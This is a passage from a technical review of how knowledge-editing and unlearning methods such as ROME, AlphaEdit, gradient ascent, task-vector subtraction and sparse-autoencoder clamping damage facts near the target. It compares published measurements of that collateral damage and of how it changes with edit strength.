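The only difference from ROME's formula is the λ in the denominator, which shrinks the whole edit. In the unprotected example, λ = 0.25 reduces the tower's movement from 1 to 0.8 and the Louvre's from 0.6 to 0.48, so the Louvre still moves 0.6 times as far as the tower. For one edit, then, raising λ is the same as lowering the edit strength. To make the edit more selective, one has to change which keys go into *C*. (In a batch of many edits, λ can also change how the edits interact, so it does more than scale them.)

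Hu and colleagues measured keys in the last layer of two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The keys were mostly close to perpendicular after a correction based on *C*, but the raw keys were not. Setting *C* = *I* would therefore probably expose more neighbours to the edit, at least in that layer. These measurements cast doubt on the argument in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) that *C* is unnecessary because the key of a new fact naturally lies outside the directions that existing knowledge uses.

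### Why null-space methods protect only approximately

AlphaEdit doesn't weigh protection against the edit. It tries to rule out any change to the protected facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, describe these steps:

1. Collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix *K*₀.
2. Find the directions that these keys don't use, which form the null space. In practice, these are the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ with eigenvalues of about zero.
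3. Build a matrix *P* that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions, so that *PK*₀ = 0.
4. Apply the change Δ*P* instead of Δ.

The protected facts then keep their values however large the edit is, because (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀. If the Louvre is the only protected fact in the two-dimensional example, this method gives the last column of the first table, where the Louvre's value does not change and the Colosseum's changes by −0.75.

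The proof is correct, but real models don't satisfy its main condition. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ typically has no eigenvalues that are exactly zero. The protected keys then use every direction to some extent, and the only edit that would leave all the protected facts unchanged is no edit. Fang and colleagues make editing possible by counting eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero, but each edit then slightly changes the protected facts. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, these changes built up over many edits and often exceeded those from MEMIT, which doesn't guarantee that protected facts stay unchanged.

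A higher cut-off therefore leaves the edit more room but allows larger changes to the protected facts, while a lower one can weaken the edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that this weakening is a particular problem when the target's own key lies mostly in heavily used directions.

The sample is another source of error. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that estimating the null space from a limited number of keys makes the protection approximate. A sample of 100,000 facts may not include Notre-Dame, and the proof doesn't cover keys that use directions missing from the sample. The protection also can't extend to other facts about the Eiffel Tower, because they share the key that the edit has to change.

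Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested AlphaEdit's limits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They reproduced the original control scores, which had already fallen after 2,000 edits. On CounterFact, Llama 3's score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The original experiments went up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan went further, and performance dropped sharply by about 5,000 edits in all four models they took that far. They suggest that the edits may use up the available null space, but they couldn't explain why GPT-J largely recovered by 10,000 edits.

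AlphaEdit also mostly failed to make the intended edits in Gemma 2, a model with an extra normalisation step after each MLP. Suresh and Hariharan think this step is the cause, because it rescales the MLP's output, while AlphaEdit calculates its change to the matrix as if that output were passed on unscaled.

Removing only one association avoids the damage that builds up over repeated edits. The larger risk is probably to facts left out of the protected sample and to other facts about the same subject.

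### Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

ROME's formula includes a target vector, *v*\*, and the edit is finished when the matrix returns it. Gradient ascent has no target and only moves the model away from the forgotten text. In ordinary training, the gradient on the right token's score shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so training slows down as the model gets better at predicting the text. In gradient ascent, the gradient that lowers the score of "Paris" grows as its probability approaches zero.

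*Forgetting Has Neighbors* works through a simpler case, a linear regression in which gradient ascent removes one training example, *x*_f. With step size η, each step multiplies the model's error on that example by 1 + 2η‖*x*_f‖². After *T* steps, the prediction for another example, *x*_q, has moved by

(⟨*x*_q, *x*_f⟩ / ⟨*x*_f, *x*_f⟩) × ((1 + 2η‖*x*_f‖²)ᵀ − 1) × the initial error on *x*_f

where the superscript T is the number of steps, not a transpose. The first factor is the same overlap as in the rank-one edit with *C* = *I*. The second grows exponentially. If each step increases the error by 10%, a neighbour with an overlap of 0.6 has moved by about 0.96 times the initial error after 10 steps, and by about 70 times after 50. Language models aren't linear regressions and needn't fail at this rate, but they have the same basic problem, so someone has to choose when to stop.

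### Wrong labels conflict with nearby examples

Another way to remove an example is to keep it in training but give it a random label. For the Eiffel Tower, this could mean training the model to name a different random city each time. Unlike gradient ascent, this trains the model towards a definite output distribution, but usually the wrong one. It teaches the model to treat all cities as equally likely, whereas a model retrained without the example would probably still lean towards Paris.

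*Forgetting Has Neighbors* calls this "target mismatch" and the resulting damage near the forget set "localized collateral forgetting". Its theory covers a binary classifier. Random labels push the classifier's score for each forgotten example towards zero, where both labels are equally likely. The scores of other examples change according to how much of their representation lies in the directions spanned by the forgotten examples.

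Training on the retain set at the same time repairs only part of this damage. In the theory, training on all the retained examples can restore the retrained model's predictions for those examples, but not for new ones nearby. Suppose Notre-Dame is missing from the retain set, and its representation is half the Louvre's, which is in the retain set, plus half the Eiffel Tower's. If a retrained model would give the tower a score of 2 in favour of Paris, and training on random labels forces that score to 0, Notre-Dame's score ends up 1 too low. More training on the Louvre won't fix this, because the error comes from the tower's half.

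The experiments used image classifiers. In the main one, the model had to forget half of its training images of couches, and the ideal result was to match a model retrained without them. These are the accuracies, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Forgotten couches | Retained couches | New couches | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
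| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Gradient ascent clearly fits the theory. Compared with retraining, it lost only 2.5 points on all new images but 33.1 on the retained couches and 18.6 on new couches. Random labels also damaged performance on the retained couches but not on new ones, although the theory predicts damage to both. One possible reason is that the model hadn't forgotten much, since it still recognised 73.2% of the couches it was supposed to forget.

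*Forgetting Has Neighbors* proposes Local Teacher Distillation, which replaces the forgotten images' random labels with labels from a small network trained on the most similar retained images. On the forgotten and retained couches, this came much closer than random labels did to matching retraining, but it did worse than they did on new couches.

Another comparison changed only the images that the small network learned from. When these were chosen at random, the final model recognised 20.0% of the forgotten couches, compared with 47.4% for a retrained model, so poor labels made it forget too much. It recognised 37.6% of new couches, compared with 43.0% when the small network had learned from similar images. That difference is in the predicted direction but no larger than the variation between runs.

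No one has shown that target mismatch works the same way in language models, though the main prediction, that damage depends on closeness to the forget set, seems to hold. *PreUnlearn* reports that the best predictors of damage in language models were features describing how the forget set relates to the test questions. The theory suggests that replacing the tower's location with a spread of answers weighted towards plausible cities would do less harm than replacing it with a random city or a confident "Rome". Using "I don't know" as the replacement might also conflict with nearby facts, if the model learns to give the same reply for the Louvre.

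### Attention can carry the edit to unrelated facts

Even if the Louvre's key did not overlap with the Eiffel Tower's, the model could still misplace the Louvre if the text had mentioned the tower first. When the model predicts the next token, its attention heads weight each earlier token and copy information from those with high weights. If an edit makes the tower's internal representation unusually prominent, heads that should copy information about the Louvre may copy from the tower instead.

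Wang and colleagues call this attention drift and offer three kinds of evidence from ROME edits to GPT-J. First, they ran the edited model on control prompts that followed the edited statement and copied some of its internal outputs into the unedited model. The whole edit lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying the attention outputs from six layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points, although ROME hadn't changed any attention weights.

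They then compared prompts and found that the more attention shifted to the last token of the edited subject, the more likely the model was to give the edit's new answer. The correlation was 0.55 when the edited statement came first and 0.53 for other facts about the same subject. Shifts towards other tokens had somewhat weaker correlations, of 0.49 and 0.42 respectively.

The best evidence that attention drift causes much of the failure comes from reversing it. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54.0% in one of the two tests and 89.6% in the other. Adding a penalty to existing editors for drift in the worst-affected heads also greatly improved the control scores, with almost no loss of successful edits.

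Holmov and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT need this excess attention to work, but the edits can be far stronger than necessary. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the new answers had 86.6% after editing with ROME. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the probabilities were tiny both before and after editing, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

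Neither *C* nor a null-space projection can block this route. They limit what the matrix returns for other keys, but this damage comes from the tower's own new value, which the edit was supposed to change. Subtracting "Paris" without inserting anything may be less risky than inserting a new answer, even a refusal, because it leaves no new answer for attention to copy.

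## How far does the damage spread?

If an edit affects other facts in proportion to their overlap with the target, the damage should be smaller for control facts less related to the target. Removing the Eiffel Tower's location should harm the model's knowledge of the Louvre more than its knowledge of the Colosseum, and harm its knowledge of ethanol's boiling point least. *PreUnlearn* measured this pattern for 100 removals, though each one removed a set of texts instead of a single association.

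### Perplexity near the target and far from it

The texts were Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103 that the models had probably seen in training. A clustering algorithm sorted the passages into ten topics, and each topic supplied ten forget sets of 50 passages. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unlearned each set separately with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. Gradient ascent and NPO both lower the probability of the forgotten text, but NPO pushes less hard as that text becomes less likely. UNDIAL trains the model on its own earlier predictions, with the scores of the unwanted tokens reduced.

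*PreUnlearn* measures damage as the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before, so 1 means no change. As a check, it also put multiple-choice questions about the passages to the Llama models that had undergone gradient ascent. These are the average results for gradient ascent on Llama:

| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
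| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Perplexity more than doubled even on unrelated topics, but accuracy there fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Perplexity counts every token, and gradient ascent makes a model worse at predicting ordinary words as well as facts, so a high perplexity ratio can exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The effect of distance also looks weaker when measured by accuracy, which fell by 9.3 points on the forget set and 3.6 on the same topic, only 0.7 more than on unrelated topics. The edited models still answered more than half of the forget-set questions correctly, so most of the target knowledge remained.

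Damage followed the same order for both models and all three methods, from most on the forget set to least on other topics. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied forget-set perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65 across the two models. NPO and UNDIAL also did far less damage elsewhere, but that doesn't make them more precise, because they had much less effect on the target too.

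The choice of forget set also mattered. *PreUnlearn* reports that, for gradient ascent on Llama, the most and least affected of the 100 sets differed by a factor of 2.15. This figure may be a mistake, because the paper also gives 2.15 as the ratio of 5.20 to 2.42, where the arithmetic is correct.

*RippleBench* plots the average loss of accuracy at each distance from the target instead of using the three groups. It uses 352,961 questions on Wikipedia topics of varying similarity to hazardous biology. After unlearning with ELM, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model recovered smoothly as the questions got further from the target. After unlearning with gradient difference or with TAR, which is meant to resist later retraining, accuracy fell steeply and stayed low at every distance. The curves were nearly identical on three other models, the largest with 34 billion parameters,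 which suggests that the shape of the curve depends mostly on the method.

*RippleBench* also found much larger losses on the original test questions than on new questions about the same or very similar topics. Small losses close to the target may therefore mean that the edit suppressed answers to particular questions without removing the knowledge behind them.

### The collateral damage ratio

To compare edits that forget by different amounts, *PreUnlearn* divides the damage to the controls by the effect on the target:

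ρ = log(control perplexity after ÷ before) / log(target perplexity after ÷ before)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so each logarithm is the increase in that loss. A ρ of 0 means the edit did not damage the controls, 1 means it damaged the controls and the target equally, and anything above 1 means it damaged the controls more.

For gradient ascent on Llama, the averages in the table give log(2.42)/log(5.20) ≈ 0.54 for other topics and 0.81 for the same topic. These are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average of the ratios for individual forget sets. Using falls in accuracy instead gives 0.31 and 0.39, so less knowledge seems to have been lost than the perplexity figures suggest.

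For a single association, it makes sense to score only the answer, because the other words in the sentence aren't part of the target. The perplexity of a one-token answer is 1 divided by its probability. Suppose an edit reduces the probability of "Paris" from 80% to 1% for the Eiffel Tower and, as in the earlier example, from 80% to 30% for the Louvre. Then

ρ = log(80/30) / log(80/1) ≈ 0.98 / 4.38 ≈ 0.22

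The ratio can mislead in two situations. If a harsher edit lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.01% for the tower and leaves it at 30% for the Louvre, ρ falls to 0.11, although the damage to the Louvre association is the same. And if an edit does almost nothing, raising perplexity by 5% on the target and 3% on the controls, ρ is 0.61, which looks worse than what gradient ascent did to other topics. A report should therefore give both changes in perplexity alongside the ratio.

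### Predicting the damage before the edit

*PreUnlearn* also tried to predict ρ without running the edit. It described each pair of forget set and evaluation set by 80 features, including text length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. (An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, here computed by a separate small model.) It trained three kinds of regression model on nine topics, then used them to predict ρ for the tenth.

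The best regression for each combination of model and method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ on the new topic. But the best regression can't be known in advance, and choosing the one that did best in cross-validation on the first nine topics gives a range of 50% to 87%. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one regression explained 87% of the variation in cross-validation but 26% on the new topic. With only one new topic, all of these figures are rough.

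A tester may only need to rank the controls by risk, but *PreUnlearn* gives conflicting results on how well this works. In one place, it reports rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. In another, it reports 0.54 and 0.59 for Llama under what it describes as the same procedure, and it doesn't explain the difference. It is safer to rely on the lower figures. At that level, the predictions would help a tester decide which controls to check first, but they are much too weak to replace testing the edited model.

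The distance between the average embeddings was the strongest single predictor. Its rank correlation when used alone was 0.43 for gradient ascent (0.54 with the full set of features), 0.35 for NPO (0.56) and 0.60 for UNDIAL (0.59). Sorting candidate controls by their similarity to the target therefore gives part of the benefit of the full set with less work.

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that after unlearning, a model's replies changed most on the retained examples closest to the forget set in its internal representations. They measured change by how many words the old and new replies shared in the same order, so some of the change may just be rewording. They then used these nearby examples more often in training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 under one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 under another,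 with little change in forgetting. The unedited model scored 87.6, so the method recovered about a quarter of the loss.

The distances changed by only 1.1% on average during training, so measuring them once, before the edit, seems to be enough for this method.

### Searching for lost knowledge

Controls chosen in advance can only reveal damage in the areas they test. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead searched for "knowledge holes", which are valid questions not covered by the forget set that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

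The first test used harmless questions on adjacent topics, which a language model wrote from keywords in each forgotten text. For a text about the Eiffel Tower, the keyword "Eiffel" might lead to a question about the bridges Gustave Eiffel's company built.

The wider search used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to generate questions. The unlearned model answered each question, and a third model judged the answer. The generator received a larger reward for valid questions that led to worse answers, and the largest for gibberish answers. It also received a reward for variety, to keep it from repeating one successful question.

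They tested four unlearned models of about 7 billion parameters. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers, GAKL combines it with a KL penalty on the retain set, and NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. These three removed 50 harmful question-and-answer samples, while RMU removed hazardous biology. A judge then scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or nonsensical reply:

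| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Generated questions scoring 1 | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

Before unlearning, the models scored 1 on none of the adjacent questions and on at most 1% of the generated ones. The damage hardly showed in MMLU scores, but some of it showed in scores on other fixed benchmarks. For example, LLMU's accuracy on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 79.9% to 69.2%.

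For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the generated questions also exposed failures on subjects such as food, history and mythology. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model just repeated the word "here". For RMU, the failures were mostly in virology and vaccines, close to what it had removed.

Ko and colleagues kept a generated question only if the unlearned model's answer had earned the generator the maximum reward. They had therefore selected for failures before they calculated RMU's 98.7% failure rate, so that figure doesn't mean that RMU destroyed nearly all of the model's knowledge. They chose the adjacent questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers, so the rates of 31.7% to 75.2% are fairer estimates. But those rates apply only to questions close to the forgotten texts, and they come from just 105 questions for RMU and 161 for the others.

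Single runs are also unreliable. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with different random seeds, adjusting all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. The average score on adjacent questions fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

The reward also affected which failures they found. Only gibberish could receive the maximum reward, so the final set should contain few fluent falsehoods such as "The Louvre is in Lyon". Removing one association may be more likely to cause falsehoods like this than gibberish. A tester could change the reward to favour false answers, then write new questions of the same kinds to estimate how common each failure is. Running the same search on the unedited model would show how many failures it finds without the edit.

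Ko and colleagues tried to prevent the failures they had found by adding 600 generated questions and 100 adjacent ones to LLMU's retain set and unlearning again. The average score on those 600 questions rose only from 1.11 to 2.25, and another search found new failures.

### What counts as near?

The Colosseum prompt resembles the Eiffel Tower prompt in wording, the Arc de Triomphe is close to the tower in topic, and some other fact may be close to it only inside the model. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, separated the effects of topic and wording in an unusually narrow removal, of facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They tested forgetting on 25 facts and used several kinds of controls. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning on an older dataset:

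| Controls | Example | Unedited | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Close topics | The shuttle Columbia | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| More distant topics | Other space missions | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Same form of question | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
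| Shared word | Depth of the Challenger Deep | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| General knowledge | Year of Julius Caesar's assassination | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

All three methods destroyed most of the model's other knowledge about the shuttle. (The scores on these questions are all multiples of 4, which suggests there were only about 25 of them.) Damage to the rest of the model's knowledge spread differently with each method. NPO's damage mostly followed topic. RMU spared close topics, but the model lost a fifth of its score on questions that shared a word with the target. With gradient difference, the model lost three fifths of its score on distant topics and five sixths on questions of the same form as the target, such as one about Usain Bolt's sprint time. That method damaged same-form questions more than many questions about other space missions.

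*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes an earlier finding that unlearning does the most damage to answers to questions with the same form as the forgotten ones, because it uses questions and answers. This pattern fits gradient difference, but not NPO or RMU. In the Eiffel Tower example, the Colosseum prompt would reveal this kind of damage.

Closeness in topic is also hard to measure automatically. *RippleBench* ranks Wikipedia articles by the similarity of their embeddings, and its nearest neighbours for Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, include an album of that name, the blood orange and the colour orange. Even accurate links between subjects may not predict the damage. *PrivUn* (2026) found that the side effects of unlearning personal data didn't follow explicit relationships such as social networks, so removing one person's details won't necessarily damage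 a friend's details more than a stranger's.

Overlap in the model's internal representations is closer to the cause of the damage. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that damage to knowledge that wasn't targeted for removal followed this overlap, even between subjects with no obvious connection. The measured overlap can depend on the layer and token position, and measuring it directly requires access to the model's internals. A tester who can only query the model can estimate it from an open model of the same family, which worked in the study's tests.

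The choice of examples in the retain set can also affect how far the damage spreads. In the older dataset, the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, so the model had no training examples that preserved the word's other uses. Peleg and colleagues built a new dataset whose retain set included nearby topics, similar questions and words shared with the forget set. With gradient difference, the average score on the controls rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, not far below the unedited model's 51.1%. With NPO, it fell from 40.8% to 39.8%, though the new data greatly improved forgetting.

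### From sets of texts to one association

These studies all remove more than one association. A set of 50 Wikipedia passages contains hundreds of facts, and *PreUnlearn* measures distances between the averages of whole sets. Its "same topic" group is also broad, because a topic could contain from 202 to 3,276 passages. The Louvre might be grouped with the Eiffel Tower or with other museums.

Removing one association should do less damage to distant facts, because it usually takes a much smaller change to the model. The damage very close to the target could still be worse than the averages suggest, because facts about the same subject would make up only a tiny part of a Wikipedia topic. Those facts were the worst affected in the Challenger experiments, and single ROME edits to GPT-J also spoiled about half of them.

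The linear-regression theory in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* covers the removal of a single example. In this theory, the extra squared error on a retained example grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. An example with an overlap of 0.6 has four times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.3, so the damage falls quickly as overlap decreases. It is unknown whether the damage falls as quickly when a language model loses one association.

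A tester can measure how far the damage from a particular edit spreads. Before editing, they can rate how similar each control fact is to the target in topic, in wording and, if they have the weights of the model or a close relative, in internal representation. After editing, they can plot the damage to each control against each kind of similarity. The controls should include some randomly chosen facts, because the test would otherwise miss damage unrelated to any of the three.

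## What happens when an edit is made stronger or negative?

Nearly every editing method has an adjustable strength, so each pair of target and control scores applies to only one setting. At a lower strength, the same edit might have left the model's knowledge of the Louvre intact but failed to remove the Eiffel Tower's location. At a higher strength, it might have damaged the model's knowledge of ethanol too. A strength sweep checks for this by repeating the tests at many settings.

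### Subtracting a whole task

Ilharco and colleagues tested their subtraction method on whole tasks in 2022. If fine-tuning on a task changes a model's weights from θ to θ′, the difference, τ = θ′ − θ, is a task vector, and the edit is

edited weights = θ − λτ

Here λ is the edit strength, equivalent to α in other methods. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = −1 the formula gives the fine-tuned model.

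They applied this to CLIP, a family of models that match images with descriptions. The targets were eight tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or makes of car, and the control was ImageNet, a general test of image recognition. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the largest model, ViT-L/14:

| Edit | Target tasks (average) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuning (adds τ) | 94.0 | 72.6 |
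| Subtracting τ | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Gradient ascent scores best at forgetting on the target tasks, but it leaves the model unable to recognise much of anything. It ruined GPT-2 Large in the same way while eliminating toxic outputs. Another target score, the average toxicity rating of the model's outputs, rose suspiciously from 0.06 to 0.45, probably because the classifier couldn't make sense of gibberish.

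The loss on ImageNet after subtraction is small partly because λ was chosen to limit it. λ was the highest value, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, that kept at least 95% of the original control accuracy, or at least 71.7% for this model. The main finding is how far target accuracy fell within that limit. Gradient ascent used the ordinary fine-tuning settings and apparently had no such limit, so the table compares a method whose strength was carefully chosen with one whose strength was not. Stopping gradient ascent at the same control accuracy would have been a fairer test, though it might still have done worse than subtraction.

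The random vector tests whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. Ilharco and colleagues drew random numbers, scaled them so that each layer changed by as much as it does in the task vector, and used the result in place of the task vector. ImageNet accuracy was 72.9%, the same as after subtracting the task vector, but target accuracy fell by only 3.9 points instead of 45.8. On GPT-2 Large, the random vector changed neither the share of toxic outputs nor the perplexity. The edit's direction therefore matters much more than its size.

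Accuracy varied widely between tasks around the average of 19.0%. It fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on one set of scenes. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so a model that scores 2.7% must still distinguish the digits to some extent to avoid the right answer so consistently. Choosing the highest strength within a control limit can push accuracy below chance in this way. A lower λ would probably have been enough for the digits.

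ImageNet, used as the control task, is also unlike digit recognition. The task vectors for handwritten digits and for house numbers in street photographs were among the most similar, so subtracting one would probably reduce accuracy on the other task. Measuring accuracy on ImageNet would not detect that damage.

### Turning one feature down

Farrell and colleagues ran a much narrower sweep in 2024 on a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has an activation, *a*, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a token, and a direction, *d*, along which it contributes to the model's internal vector.

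They chose a feature in the middle of the older of their two Gemma models. It responded to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The test was a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the unedited model answered correctly with option A. Whenever the feature became active, they clamped it, meaning that they set it to a fixed value, and they repeated this for values from 0 to −200:

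| Clamped value | Answer to the question | Added loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, with over 99% probability | Not noticeable |
| −5 | Almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | A weakens and C gains | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C, with over 99% probability | Very small |
| Below −20 | Roughly constant | Grows by several orders of magnitude |

Values more negative than −20 only added damage, though it was still small in absolute terms, and the model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any value down to −30. Someone who tested only 0 would have concluded that the feature was unrelated to the question, and starting at −100 would have meant applying about five times as much suppression as necessary.

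Setting the feature to zero did nothing because it removes only the feature's own contribution, and the model can often reach the answer from everything else in its internal vector. Clamping the feature to −*c* moves that vector by −(*a* + *c*)*d*, where *a* is the feature's activation and *d* is its direction, and this larger change overrides the rest of the vector. If the activation on some token is 2, zeroing it moves the vector by −2*d*, while clamping it to −20 moves it by −22*d*, eleven times as far.

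The clamp may not have removed any knowledge about bats. The feature was active mainly on the text of option A, so the edit mostly changed how the model represented that option. The model might have avoided A because this representation was distorted. A prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" has no options to distort, so a clamp that works on multiple-choice questions could fail there.

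The result also depended on the order of the options. The edit made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders. For other questions and features, that number ranged from 2 to 24. A model that guessed would be right in about 6 orders, so the 5 remaining right answers are not evidence that the knowledge survived. However, a sweep that used only the original order would have made the removal look complete.

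Farrell and colleagues then tried other randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but had large side effects. Only the biology features changed the answer without large side effects.

### More features, and a test of their directions

Clamping one feature changes the answers to only a few questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in their newer Gemma model, at values from −1 to −100. Clamping 10 features added less loss on web text than clamping 20 or 50. They also compared clamping with RMU at various settings. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it appeared to add less loss on web text.

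The better method therefore depends on the control. The MMLU result deserves more weight for a question about collateral knowledge, because loss on web text averages over all tokens, most of which don't depend on a particular fact. Farrell and colleagues concluded that clamping had side effects similar to or larger than those of RMU.

They also tested whether the features' directions mattered. The original features still determined when the edit was applied, but the edit now pushed the model along the directions of randomly chosen features. In the newer Gemma model, this removed much less knowledge and added more loss. In the older model, random directions worked as well as the original ones.

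The result for the older model suggests that the features acted as a detector for biology text, and that a large push in almost any direction then disrupted whatever the model was doing. Farrell and colleagues mention a similar explanation for RMU. Such an edit can be useful for blocking a whole subject, but it is much too blunt for removing a single association. If a detector for the Eiffel Tower triggers a random push, the model will probably lose the tower's material and designer along with its location, and the experiment won't show how the model represents the location.

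A random-direction test needs the same triggers, layer and size of push as the real edit. It should also use several random directions, since a single one could be unusually harmful or harmless by chance.

### Conditional clamping

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by intervening less often. They selected features that were common in hazardous biology texts but rare in harmless ones, and ignored very weak activations. One version, Clamp Prime, sets the selected features to −300. The other, Refusal Clamp, uses them only as triggers. When one of them passes a threshold, it sets a different feature, which an automatic labelling tool associated with refusal, to −500. These are the accuracies on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, in percent:

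| Edit | Hazardous biology | Selected MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

The combined score is *R*(MMLU) × (1 − *R*(hazardous)), where *R* is the share of the model's original above-chance accuracy that remains, capped at 1. Refusal Clamp has the best score but also the lowest MMLU accuracy. It removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU and did more damage, and under this formula the extra removal slightly outweighs the extra damage.

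The lead is tiny, since about four more wrong answers on the 725 MMLU questions would have erased it. The table also lists the best-scoring setting for each method, which favours settings that scored well on these questions by chance. It can't show how much MMLU accuracy RMU would lose if someone strengthened it until its accuracy on hazardous biology fell to 27.2%.

The value of −500 is also odd because, if the refusal label is right, pushing that feature far below zero should make the model less likely to refuse. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the edited model with added text designed to make it give the hazardous answer, the model produced gibberish. That fits the idea that the feature acts as a detector and triggers a push that disrupts the model. Pushing in a random direction instead could test this.

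### What theory predicts about strength

Clamping experiments show where a particular edit starts to work, but not why the curve has that shape. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the curve's shape for steering, which adds α times a fixed direction to a model's internal vectors. The direction is the average internal vector for texts that express a concept minus the average for texts that don't, so a positive α adds the concept and a negative α suppresses it.

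Their model is much simpler than a real one. It fits its training data perfectly, and each token belongs to exactly one concept. The score it gives each possible next token is also a linear function of the internal vector, so steering adds a fixed amount to each score for every unit of α. Turning scores into probabilities involves exponentials, which gives

*P*_α(*w*) = *P*₀(*w*) exp(α*M*(*w*)) / Σ *P*₀(*u*) exp(α*M*(*u*))

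where the sum covers every token *u*. *P*₀ is the probability before steering. *M*(*w*) is the average log-probability of token *w* after texts that express the concept minus its average after the comparison texts. For a direction based on texts about Paris, "Paris" would have a high *M*.

The formula implies that the probability of the target concept always rises with the edit strength α, in a roughly S-shaped curve. Small changes in α have little effect near the flat ends of the curve and a large effect in the steep middle. The probabilities of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall, and the strength at which they peak depends on the prompt. A strength that suits one target prompt can therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

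Damage behaves differently. For small α, the average increase in the model's loss is approximately

½α² × the average variance of *M* over the possible next tokens

There is no linear term in α, because a model that already fits its data perfectly is at a minimum of its loss, so an edit in either direction makes it worse. The CLIP results look similar. Adding the task vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.9 points, and subtracting them lowered it by 2.6.

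Steering therefore adds little loss when α is near zero. In the invented example below, going from α = −0.1 to α = −0.2 roughly doubles the fall in the probability of "Paris", from 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, but quadruples the added loss. Removing an association usually takes a much stronger edit, and the approximation doesn't apply to edits that strong.

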